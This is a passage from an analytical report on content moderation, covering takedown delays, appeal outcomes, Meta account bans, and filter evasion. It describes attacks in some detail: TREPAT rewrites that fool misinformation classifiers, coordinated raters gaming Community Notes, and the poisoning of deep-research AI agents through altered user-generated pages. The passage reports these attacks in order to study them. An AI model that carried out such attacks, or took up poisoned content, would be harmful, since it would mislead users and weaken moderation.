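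Two systems can score the same text differently and still make the same decision, because each has its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that Mistral's service flags text scoring above 0.63 and OpenAI's flags text scoring above 0.40. The study also measures disagreement between systems rather than error. For example, Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03 on average. The researchers count high scores on these sentences as false positives, but a platform that bans praise of hate groups would want to remove them.

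The sentences were artificial and in English, so the size of the differences may not carry over to real posts. Even so, a platform that replaces one model with another, as Meta did when it moved from Gemini to Muse Spark, should expect some decisions to change. A sudden change in what it removes can therefore come from the new model rather than from manipulation.

### One full day of Twitter

Test collections contain far more hate than a real platform, and none of the tests above shows how many violations a platform removes in practice. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. The researchers started with all 375 million public tweets from 24 hours in September 2022 and drew samples totaling 540,000 tweets in eight languages. Three people labeled each sampled tweet according to Twitter's hate speech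 policy. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and their authors may have deleted some of those. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's decision, explain 8.6%. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. For scams, the difference was 29 points. Tweets that threatened or encouraged violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

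Disguise was probably not the main reason. The best available classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so much of the hate was not well hidden. But removing everything in that top 3.2% would have been a disaster for valid speech. With 0.29% of tweets hateful, the precision would be roughly

(0.5 × 0.29%) / 3.2% ≈ 4.5%

or about one hateful tweet in 22 removals. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that such classifiers should choose which tweets people review, and that Twitter could have prevented much more exposure to hate by paying for more reviewers.

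This study is much stronger evidence about missed violations than a collection of complaints, because the researchers sampled tweets without knowing what Twitter had done with them. But it covers only one day, and Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month later, so the results are weak evidence about X today. The labelers also often disagreed about what counts as hateful.

### Removal after most people have seen the post

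Tonneau and colleagues counted a tweet as removed whether Twitter took it down within an hour or after four months, although the delay can greatly affect how many people see it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined 10,811 posts by US news sources that disappeared from Facebook around the time of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook posts received 90% of their engagement, such as likes and comments, within 30 hours. In the period before the attack, removals prevented 21% of the engagement the posts would probably have received. When Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack, it prevented less than 1%.

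Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, call this measure "prevented dissemination". In simplified form, it is

prevented dissemination = 1 − (engagement before removal / engagement expected without removal)

A study of public Facebook posts from news providers in three languages found that removing posts prevented 24% to 30% of their expected engagement (Northeastern Global News, 2025). At that rate, a post on course for 1,000 reactions would already have had 700 to 760 when Facebook removed it. Most of the removed posts were spam, so the figure may differ for hate speech or threats.

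Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the EU's database of moderation decisions to measure how long illegal content stayed online in 2024. They assumed that the share still online after t days follows the curve

share still online = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average delay. Their estimates of τ were about 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. Even at TikTok's speed, about 85% of the content would still be online after one day.

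The ranking of platforms is misleading because they removed different kinds of content. Copyright violations made up 92% of YouTube's records. For hate speech alone, the average delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. The figures also cover only content that a platform eventually removed and classified as illegal, which is less than 1% of the decisions in the database.

Truong and colleagues then simulated how posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removing illegal content after an average delay of less than nine hours prevented at least 95% of its spread. With a delay of one day, removal reduced views by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation. The simulated users saw only posts shared by accounts they followed, so the model is a poorer fit for TikTok, which mostly recommends videos from strangers.

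Platforms say they usually act within a day of receiving a notice, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the content. Evading the filter for even two days is therefore worthwhile, because the post may by then have reached most of the audience it would ever have had. The platform will still count the post as a successful removal when it later takes it down. If reviewers are given less time, however, they will remove more valid posts.

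### Disputes at Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms under the DSA. Its staff compare a platform's decision with the platform's own rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes and decided about 10,300. In 72% of those decisions, it never received the content from the platform, so it ruled for the user by default. In the other 2,900 or so, its staff reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

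In about half of the reviewed cases, users had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of these cases.

| Platform | Decisions reviewed | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |
| Total | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

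The Centre reviewed nearly 600 cases in which a platform had removed a user's content, and overturned the removal in 52% of them. The rates were 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram.

Davies, in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, presents the report as showing that platforms are "systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies". The 1,006 overturned decisions are real failures by the Centre's judgment, but they do not show how often platforms get such decisions wrong. That depends on how disputes reach the Centre. Let D be the share of disputed decisions that it overturns, and suppose a wrong decision is k times as likely to reach it as a right one. The platform's actual error rate e then follows from

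e / (1 − e) = (D / (1 − D)) / k

If right and wrong decisions were equally likely to reach the Centre (k = 1), the 70% would be the true error rate. It would be 19% if wrong decisions were ten times as likely to reach the Centre as right ones, and 2.3% if they were a hundred times as likely. k is unknown, but wrong decisions are probably much more likely to be disputed, as with ordinary appeals.

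The ranking of platforms is uncertain for the same reason. If k were 20 for TikTok and 5 for YouTube, their error rates would be about 20% and 22%, and TikTok would rank slightly better.

Three groups that monitor hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, also have a large influence on the results, because they supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed disputes about posts left up. They look for harmful posts that moderation missed, and some collect them to show regulators a pattern. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Most of those posts were in Slovak, so weak filters for a small language could explain many of the misses even if nobody disguised the posts.

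Platforms often do nothing after they lose a dispute. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

The Centre's data are even less useful for finding attacks on valid accounts. Users sent more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 cases. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. It also does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child abuse material, so its data exclude several methods that attackers use to get other people's accounts banned.

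### Wrongful restrictions at Meta in 2026

According to Constantin, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some who had judged accounts and appeals, months after announcing its shift to AI reviewers. Complaints about lost business accounts resembled the case of the Hansons' English-teaching business. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again within days for copyright reasons, then restored it once more. Meta blamed its older tools for the bans The New York Times raised and cited its internal test of AI reviewers.

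On 4 June, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban. Its *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) upheld Meta's ban because the account had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. But the Board was concerned about due process in how Meta disables accounts. Its *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision* criticizes a "two-system" approach that lacks transparency and consistency. One of the two systems is "one and done", which suggests that a single severe violation can end an account. Under such a rule, a hacker would need to publish only one sufficiently bad post to get an account's owner banned.

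The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, according to its *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. The comments show that account bans are a widespread concern, but commenters, like people who file disputes, are not a random sample.

That autumn, Meta restricted several political accounts shortly before elections. *Meta Blocks President Lula's Facebook Page and Campaign Ads* (Cunha, 2026) reports that Meta disabled the Facebook page of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on 23 September and restricted his campaign's ad account. Meta gave his party no reason at the time. The page was back online by 25 September. Novara Media's *Facebook Blocks Lula's Campaign Ads Just Days Before Brazil Election* (2026) dates a brief block on the page's ads to 25 September, so the reports may describe two incidents or give different dates for the same one.

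Two campaign groups found that Meta's ad checks missed ads that broke its rules. In August, Amnesty International submitted 15 AI-generated ads with disinformation about the Brazilian election, and Meta failed to block most of them. In September, Meta approved 87% of the ads in a similar test by Eko. Because the groups wrote these ads to break the rules, the results show that Meta's checks were weak but not how common such ads were.

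Meta also removed content linked to No Kings, a protest movement against US President Donald Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board criticized these removals and others related to the Brazilian election, and that critics complained of suppression. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) adds that Meta took down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems for all three cases but has continued to automate more of its moderation.

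### How to tell an attack from an ordinary error

To show that an attack caused an error, investigators need evidence that someone attempted the attack and that the attempt changed the decision. The table lists both kinds of evidence for each type of attack.

| Suspected attack | Evidence of an attempt | Evidence that it caused the error |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised post | An alteration with no other plausible purpose | The filter catches the same post without the alteration |
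| False reports | Connected accounts report the same target together | The platform acted because of those reports |
| Poisoned training data | Connected accounts supplied misleading examples or labels | A filter trained without them makes the right decision |
| Stolen account | An unfamiliar login or changed contact details | The post that led to the ban appeared after the takeover |

Outsiders can sometimes run the first test themselves, as Shukla and colleagues did with their altered phrases. The others require a platform's internal records.

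Without those records, people tend to rely on timing, which is weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change the odds that an error came from an attack:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if there was an attack / chance of the clue if there was not)

As an invented example, suppose that one in 100 wrongful restrictions of political accounts comes from an attack. Suppose also that 60% of attacks happen just before an election, compared with 20% of ordinary errors, because campaigns post and advertise more at that time. A restriction just before an election would then have only about a 3% chance of being the result of an attack. Stronger evidence would be that hundreds of connected accounts reported the page within an hour. If that happens in half of all attacks but only one in 1,000 ordinary errors, it would raise the chance from 1% to about 83%, even ignoring the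 timing. Platforms make millions of wrong removals every quarter, so some will inevitably affect prominent accounts at awkward moments.

JuneteenthNY, whose accounts were hacked, is the strongest candidate for a wrong ban caused by an attack, though the link between the takeover and the ban is unproven. There is no public evidence that anyone falsely reported the Hansons or the influencer, or broke into their accounts. The ban that the Oversight Board reviewed was correct, so there is no error to explain.

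The political cases do not pass either, because none of the reports on Lula's campaign, No Kings or the Florida candidate describes coordinated complaints, stolen accounts or any other sign of an outside attack. Meta's explanation, "errors in its systems", also suggests there was no attack. A company accused of political bias would have good reason to mention an attack if it had found one, as Meta has done with networks of false reporters in the past. But the phrase could also cover an automated system that acted on false reports, so it does not rule out an attack.

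The critics mostly suspect Meta itself. Testing that suspicion requires different evidence, such as internal instructions or a comparison of how often Meta wrongly restricted accounts on each side. Three well-known cases cannot provide that comparison, because journalists are more likely to hear about some campaigns than others. Meta's own explanation may not settle the matter, at least in Brazil, where prosecutors, courts and UN experts have responded to the restrictions, according to The Rio Times' *Meta Election Restrictions in Brazil, 22 Oct* (2026). The most useful records would show whether a classifier, a match with known material or a user's report triggered each restriction, and whether the same fault affected unrelated accounts at the same time.

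## Effects on the spread of misinformation

A moderator can usually recognize an insult or a nude image on sight, but a false claim often looks exactly like a true one. "The polling station on Mill Road closes at six tonight" may help people vote or stop them from voting, depending on whether it is true. A filter has to compare the claim with evidence from outside the post, and that evidence may be missing, disputed or out of date. *CommunityFact* (2026), a test collection that bases its true and false labels on user-written notes, found that 9.7% of its labels disagreed with independent judgments. Some of those cases concerned contested questions, such as the status of Kashmir, where both answers were reasonable.

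Platforms also treat most false claims more mildly than abuse. According to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Platforms have put warning labels on other false claims, ranked them lower in the feed, and added notes written by users. People who post such claims therefore often want to avoid a label or keep their reach.

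A platform can find misinformation with a credibility classifier, which looks for features typical of propaganda or unreliable news. It can also use claim matching, which searches for an existing fact-check that covers the new post. Reported accuracy for misinformation classifiers may be higher than their accuracy on new false claims, because the same post can appear in both the training and the test data. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) examined five test collections and found that models correctly classified about 99% of such duplicates and more than 90% of near-duplicates.

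### Rewording posts to fool a credibility classifier

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) tests an attack called TREPAT on classifiers that recognize propaganda in short passages from news articles, check a claim against supplied evidence, detect rumors in Twitter threads, or identify extremely partisan news articles. For each of these four tasks, the researchers trained a BiLSTM (an older type of neural network), BERT, and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. They limited the attacker to 50 versions of each text because they estimated that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day.

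TREPAT splits the text into sentences or phrases. A language model rewrites each one several times in a more informal style, or a more formal one for Twitter threads. The program then breaks the rewrites into small replacements, such as "surge in" for "rise of". It tries these one at a time and measures how each affects the classifier's score. It keeps the five most promising versions, adds another replacement to each and tests them again, a method called beam search. If it runs out of replacements, the language model rewrites the best version so far. The attack stops when the classifier changes its decision or after 50 attempts.

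A simpler variant submits the language model's rewrites without breaking them up. Each cell in the table gives the simple variant's success rate, followed by the full method's.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 75% / 55% | 56% / 39% | 73% / 49% | 75% / 39% |
| Fact-checking | 79% / 58% | 64% / 44% | 57% / 33% | 55% / 34% |
| Rumors | 29% / 21% | 17% / 14% | 22% / 18% | 22% / 18% |
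| Partisan news | 43% / 21% | 30% / 19% | 23% / 15% | 23% / 13% |

Long texts were harder to attack. The Twitter threads averaged 320 words and the news articles 709, so 50 attempts covered only a small part of the possible changes. An older attack, BERT-ATTACK, never succeeded on the news articles because it used up its attempts testing which words mattered. The larger classifiers were not consistently more robust than the smaller ones.

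The simple variant succeeded more often partly because it changed more. On propaganda, its successful rewrites had average scores between 0.41 and 0.56 for similarity in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the full method. Two linguists compared TREPAT's rewrites with those of the best older attack. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. TREPAT is therefore better than its rivals, but these results don't show how many of its rewrites would still mislead readers in the same way.

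The success rates overstate the danger to a live platform. TREPAT needs the classifier's numerical score, which ordinary users do not get, and they may not even learn that a platform has demoted a post. The rates also include every changed decision, even those where the classifier began to reject a true claim. In the fact-checking task, TREPAT could also rewrite the evidence, but a person who posts a false claim cannot edit the reference article that refutes it.

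### Altered copies of fact-checked claims

Fact-checkers can review only a tiny share of posts, so platforms try to apply each verdict to every copy of the same claim. Facebook used AI to find these copies. It said it had put warning labels on more than 150 million pieces of content between March and September 2020, according to the US public broadcaster KPBS (2020).

That October, the activist group Avaaz looked for copies that Facebook had missed. Its report *How Facebook’s AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day* (2020) states that 42% of the 1,776 posts it examined had no label, although Facebook's fact-checking partners had debunked their claims. These 738 posts had an estimated 142 million views. Cropping a meme, changing its background or typing out its text was often enough to escape a label. Avaaz gave Facebook the list, and six days later 93% of the posts were still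 online without a label.

There is good evidence that altered copies of debunked posts escaped detection on Facebook, but weaker evidence that people altered them for that purpose. People crop and recreate memes for many reasons, and Avaaz could not tell who had made changes to avoid detection. CJR, a US journalism magazine, found 23 instances of one meme, only two of which had a fact-check. The main difference in the others was a missing white border on one side, and some credited a Reddit forum. In a 2021 follow-up, Avaaz examined 51 exact or slightly altered copies of debunked claims and found that 63% had no label. Exact copies should have been easy to match, so some of the missing labels were due to ordinary failures rather than evasion. Facebook took 28 days on average to label a post, so even unaltered falsehoods had plenty of time to spread.

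There appears to be no comparable public count of altered copies from recent years. Newer experiments do help explain why they escape. Claim-matching systems convert each post and each fact-check into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then look for the fact-checks closest to the post. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, had GPT-4o edit claims in ways that users commonly do, for example by adding typos, replacing names or switching to another dialect. They measured how high the correct fact-check appeared in the search results. If each claim has one correct fact-check, the score for a claim is

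score = 1 / position of the correct fact-check

or zero if it is not among the first 20. The overall score is the average over all claims, so 1 is perfect.

Altering a claim affected some models that match claims to fact-checks far more than others. Putting a whole claim in capital letters lowered one small model's score by 35 percentage points but did not affect models that ignore capitals. A single negation lowered another model's score by 27 points. NV-Embed-v2, which is based on a much larger language model, lost at most 2.4 points on a collection of short fact-checks, but 13 points on a collection of full articles when GPT-4o replaced all the names. Rewrites by GPT-4o barely lowered most models' scores on the short fact-checks and sometimes raised them. A rewording that gets past a credibility classifier may therefore still lead a matching system to the right fact-check.

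A slower second model can reorder the 50 best results, but it cannot recover a fact-check that the first search missed. With the capital letters, it reduced the loss only from 35 points to 26. Another defence is to have a language model rewrite each post in a standard form before the search. This raised a common model's score on text with typos from 0.68 to 0.78, about its score on clean text, and further training raised it to 0.89. On new claims about other topics and from another platform, rewriting and further training together raised the score only from 0.53 to 0.62. Unfamiliar kinds of claims can thus be difficult to match even when nobody has tried to disguise them.

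### The end of Meta's US fact-checking program

Claim matching helps only if someone has checked the claim and the platform uses the result. In January 2025, Meta decided to replace the outside organizations that fact-checked posts in the United States with notes written by users. If a false post now has no label because no fact-checker reviews it for Meta, the cause is this policy change rather than evasion.

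By September 2025, Meta's 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them, or about 900, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. A year later, Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July alone. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) treats the 50,000 as published notes, which works out to 0.036 per contributor. If the figure also includes unpublished notes, as the 15,000 did a year earlier, readers saw far fewer of them. In either case, the count doesn't measure how many false posts had no note.

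*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined a small set of posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labeled under the US fact-checking program, and that its notes are newer than X's. Both Mantzarlis's findings and Meta's claims can be true if Meta's users mostly write notes on posts that professional fact-checkers would not have chosen.

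In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board urged the company to keep its fact-checkers alongside the notes, having taken no position on the question in its earlier opinion, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Falsehoods can also stay up because a platform does not enforce its rules. Two fact-checking organizations reported more than 300 climate misinformation videos to YouTube and TikTok. According to Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, YouTube never answered and TikTok restricted only a small minority. The platforms knew about these videos, so the failure was in enforcement rather than detection.

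### How coordinated raters can manipulate notes

A simple vote would let the largest group decide which notes to display. X and Meta instead use a "bridging" algorithm, which favors notes that people with different views find helpful. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

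Here μ is the general tendency to give good ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The values fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. X normally displays a note only if iₙ is above 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.17, and two raters of average generosity (iᵤ = 0) have positions of +0.5 and −0.5. A partisan note with iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.8 gets predicted ratings of 0.67 and −0.13. A neutral note with iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0 gets 0.62 from both. The algorithm attributes the partisan note's enthusiastic support on one side to shared views, so only the neutral note appears.

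The algorithm infers raters' positions from their past ratings, so people can fake those positions. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated an attacker whose accounts rate older notes until the algorithm places the accounts on different sides. The accounts then all approve the same note, and the algorithm wrongly counts this as agreement between opposing sides. In the simulation, 100 accounts covered most of the normal range of positions after rating 100 notes each.

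In a calculation using real X data from January 2025, fewer than ten extra ratings were enough to push 7.0% of recent notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or 10.7% if the attacker could occupy more extreme positions. Among all notes below the threshold, the figures were 27% and 32%. Fewer than ten ratings were never enough for notes that had scored badly enough for X to classify them as unhelpful. Because a low score indicates a lack of agreement rather than a false note, these percentages do not show how many false notes an attacker could get published.

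Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone plans to verify the accounts. This estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and four of the seven researchers, who work on X's notes system, helped add another safeguard. This safeguard recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the overall one, X does not display the note. In the researchers' model, if X accepted ratings from only a random 1% of accounts, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts.

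Attackers can also try to keep a helpful note from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. When about 20% of raters marked down every helpful note from one political side, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The algorithm's filter for unreliable raters failed once there were enough of them to shift the consensus.

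Controlling 5% of raters would be a large operation on X. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people have ever rated a note there, so 5% would be about 65,000 accounts. An attacker might need far fewer to affect notes on a single topic or in a less widely used language. Even without attackers, the algorithm in Truong and colleagues' simulation left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions.

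Neither study documents a successful attack on the live platform, but data from X do show partisan behavior. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined notes that X had displayed, some of which later disappeared. Raters with dissimilar views tended to mark them down, especially when the notes cited high-quality sources. According to the study, ideological rating is a more plausible explanation than concern about the notes' quality. Thousands of people can rate this way independently, so the pattern does not prove that anyone organized it.

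Delaying a note can be almost as useful to an attacker as blocking it. Truong and colleagues cite data showing that X published only 8.3% of submitted notes from January 2021 to January 2025, and took an average of 26 hours to publish them. As an earlier section described, news posts on Facebook received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. Since late 2025, X has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). This should help notes appear sooner, but it may also leave an attacker with fewer honest ratings to outweigh.

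### True claims that get labels or lose reach

The same tools can harm accurate posts. Magomere and colleagues give the example of the claim "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and its negation. Both should lead to the same fact-check, which helps people who want to verify either one. But a platform that automatically copied the fact-check's "false" label to every matching post would also mislabel posts that correct the claim. Improving the search would not prevent this, because the platform would still have to determine whether each post supports or rejects the claim.

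*Fact-check?* (2026) examines notes that X displayed under posts whose central claim a fact-checker had judged accurate. It distinguishes notes that call the claim false from those that correct a minor detail, add context or object to what the post implies. Only notes in the first group directly contradict the fact-checker. A note under a true claim is not necessarily a mistake, since a correct statistic can still mislead if the post omits the year it comes from.

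An attacker could use faked agreement to place a misleading note under an accurate post, and the algorithm might also publish such a note without an attack. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful by the algorithm's own standard when the notes themselves were highly polarized. This figure cannot be used as an error rate for X because the condition is extreme and "unhelpful" in the simulation does not mean false.

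Reduced ranking is harder to study than labels because outsiders cannot see it. A post may reach few people because a filter demoted it or because few people were interested. A platform could estimate how many true claims lose their audience to demotion by showing a random sample of demoted posts normally and having fact-checkers review them, but this would also spread some falsehoods. Without such tests, nobody outside the platforms can tell how many true claims are affected.

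### From a missed post to views, belief and behavior

Researchers have the best data on the first step, how much misinformation people see. A project led by the fact-checking organization Science Feedback samples posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain and gives more weight to those with more views. *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) reports that in the first round, misinformation made up about 20% of the weighted posts on TikTok, 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on YouTube and Instagram, and 2% on LinkedIn. In October 2025, the share was about 25% on TikTok and 12% on YouTube, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

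These figures do not measure misinformation's share of everything people see. In the first round, only LinkedIn supplied the random sample the researchers had requested, so the other platforms' results depend on how the researchers found posts. The figures also combine falsehoods that evaded a filter, those a filter missed by accident, and those the platform allows. The rise on TikTok could come from any of the three or from a change in what people posted.

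View counts also leave out people who encounter a post's content through an AI tool. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that tools that search the web and write reports often rely on the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and other user-editable pages. In tests on three open systems, the researchers added as few as 13 words promoting a made-up product or business to the search result for one such page. Systems that received the altered result mentioned the invention in 38% to 51% of their reports. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, altering one page made the reports recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. The researchers changed only the copies that the systems received, not the live web, so they could not fully test commercial tools. Google's Gemini Deep Research may also be vulnerable,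 because about 12% of the sources it cited were user-generated. Excluding all user-generated sources stopped the attack but made the reports worse. After early publicity about the research, several online communities reported being targeted with posts meant to influence AI answers and changed their moderation.

To estimate how many views an evasion caused, researchers would have to know how many the post would have had with a label. Avaaz's count of 142 million views includes some that the posts would have received even with labels. If, for illustration, labels and lower ranking had reduced those views by 30%, their absence would account for about 43 million of them. The true reduction probably varies with how quickly the label appears. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on X's notes, concludes that a displayed note can reduce engagement with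 a post, but that delays limit the overall effect.

The evidence on belief is less direct. Avaaz estimated that the 100 most popular false or misleading Facebook stories about the 2020 US election had 162 million views, and reported a poll in which 35% of registered voters believed a false claim. The poll does not show that Facebook caused the belief. People may have heard the claim from a politician or a friend, or looked for such posts because they already believed it. Better evidence comes from research that Truong and colleagues cite, in which fact-checks and labels made people's beliefs more accurate. This suggests that people lose some protection when a post escapes its label, but it does not show how many then believe the claim.

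No study appears to have traced a post that evaded a filter to a change in behavior, such as a vote or a refused vaccination. A platform could get closer by randomly withholding labels from some users and later comparing what the two groups believe and do. However, this would leave people exposed to known falsehoods, and even a large experiment might not detect the effect of one post among the thousands that each person sees.

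## Ads beside harmful posts, and fraudulent ads

If a filter misses a post that breaks the rules and a company's ad appears next to it, the platform can lose money, because advertisers try to keep their ads away from harmful or unsuitable content, an effort known as brand safety. Ads can also break the rules, and the platform earns money from the ones its filter misses.

### How an ad ends up next to a post

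When someone opens an ordinary web page, advertisers compete in a very fast auction to show that person an ad. A "demand-side platform" collects their bids, and the winner pays for the view (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*).

Many advertisers hire a verification firm, such as DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science (IAS), to control where their ads appear. The firm can rate a page before the auction so that the advertiser does not bid on an unsuitable one. After the auction, it can block the ad or only record where it appeared. Advertisers buy these services separately. According to Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, an advertiser who wants to avoid risky content, suspicious traffic and rarely seen ad slots pays for all three. An ad can therefore contain a verification firm's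 code even if the advertiser never asked the firm to block anything.

On a social network, the platform runs the ad auction and also chooses the posts around the ad. Many platforms have used definitions from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an industry group. These definitions set a "floor" of content unfit for any advertising and several levels of risk above it. "Safety" usually refers to the floor, while "suitability" also depends on the advertiser. For example, an airline may want to avoid news about plane crashes that would not bother a shoe company.

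Meta's moderate setting excludes high-risk content, and its limited setting also excludes medium-risk content, according to the trade body IAB Europe. Advertisers can also add block lists, as Meta's *Brand Safety and Suitability* explains. X lets advertisers list up to 1,000 words and tries not to place their ads directly above or below posts that contain them. X's *3rd-Party Brand Safety Measurement Is Now Live* reports that a typical account listed about 100 words, and that X moved fewer than 0.1% of ad views as a result. Misspellings and coded words can get past these lists, as they can other text filters. X now also uses its language model, Grok, to score posts before placing ads next to them, according to PPC Land.

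### What a 99% safety rate means

In November 2023, a large technology company stopped advertising on X after the watchdog group Media Matters found ads next to hateful posts. X replied that 99% of measured ads that year had appeared next to content above GARM's brand safety floor (Fortune, 2023). These claims could both be true, because a platform that shows 1 billion ads and puts 99% of them in safe places still puts 10 million in unsafe ones. If one in 100,000 of those leads to a published screenshot, the public could see 100 images of well-known brands beside harmful posts.

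Published violation rates vary widely. DoubleVerify found safety or suitability violations for 5.8% of ads worldwide in 2023, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2024). For X, DoubleVerify put the safety rate above 99.99% and apologized for a display error that had shown customers a lower rate (Fox Business' *X platform's brand safety score for advertisers hurt by error*). The table converts such rates into numbers of ads.

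| Published rate | What it covers | Bad placements per billion ads |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | Safety and suitability, all ads in DoubleVerify's 2023 benchmark | 58 million |
| Over 97% | Suitability on X | Up to 30 million |
| Over 99% | Safety on Meta's platforms, and on X in early tests | Up to 10 million |
| Over 99.99% | Safety on X, by DoubleVerify's measure | Up to 100,000 |

A rate of 99% may also reveal little about the quality of the filter. Suppose a share q of posts is unsafe, and the platform places ads at random, each between two posts. The share of ads with no unsafe neighbor is then

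(1 − q)²

If 0.5% of posts are unsafe, placing ads at random would keep 99% of ads away from them. Meta found that less than 1% of its content was high-risk during tests of its controls, according to AdExchanger. At 1%, random placement would keep 98% of ads away from such content.

The firms that measure safety on social networks depend on the platforms for data because they cannot freely collect posts there, as they can on the open web. Social Media Today notes that Meta, Reddit and X have reported safety rates of about 99%, and cites experts' concern that platforms could choose favorable data.

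A screenshot can prove that an ad appeared next to a harmful post, but not how often this happened. A researcher whose test account follows only extremists will see far more such pairings than an ordinary user. A screenshot also doesn't show whether the post's author evaded a filter. After the Media Matters report, an X executive told Fortune that the company would label the posts as sensitive and stop the accounts from earning money. X apparently intended to leave the posts up, so the failure was at least partly in ad placement rather than removal.

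### Tests of the verification firms

In 2024, a multinational company asked Adalytics, a firm that analyzes online advertising, to check its ads. The company's suppliers had assured it that its campaigns were 100% safe. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* describes finding ads from this company and many others on racist and sexually explicit pages of Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis. Code in some of the ads suggested that the advertisers were paying for brand-safety services from DoubleVerify or IAS.

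Adalytics could also read the ratings for seven kinds of risk that an IAS server sent to web pages before the ad auction. One page had a racist slur in decorative letters as its title, and IAS rated it "veryLow" for all seven. The lettering probably wasn't the reason, because pages with plainly worded offensive titles got the same rating. IAS gave a CNN article about a space capsule a "high" rating for what was probably adult content. It gave a Reuters article about a lawsuit against Apple a "medium" rating for hate speech, and another website's article about pumpkin spice lattes a "medium" rating for alcohol.

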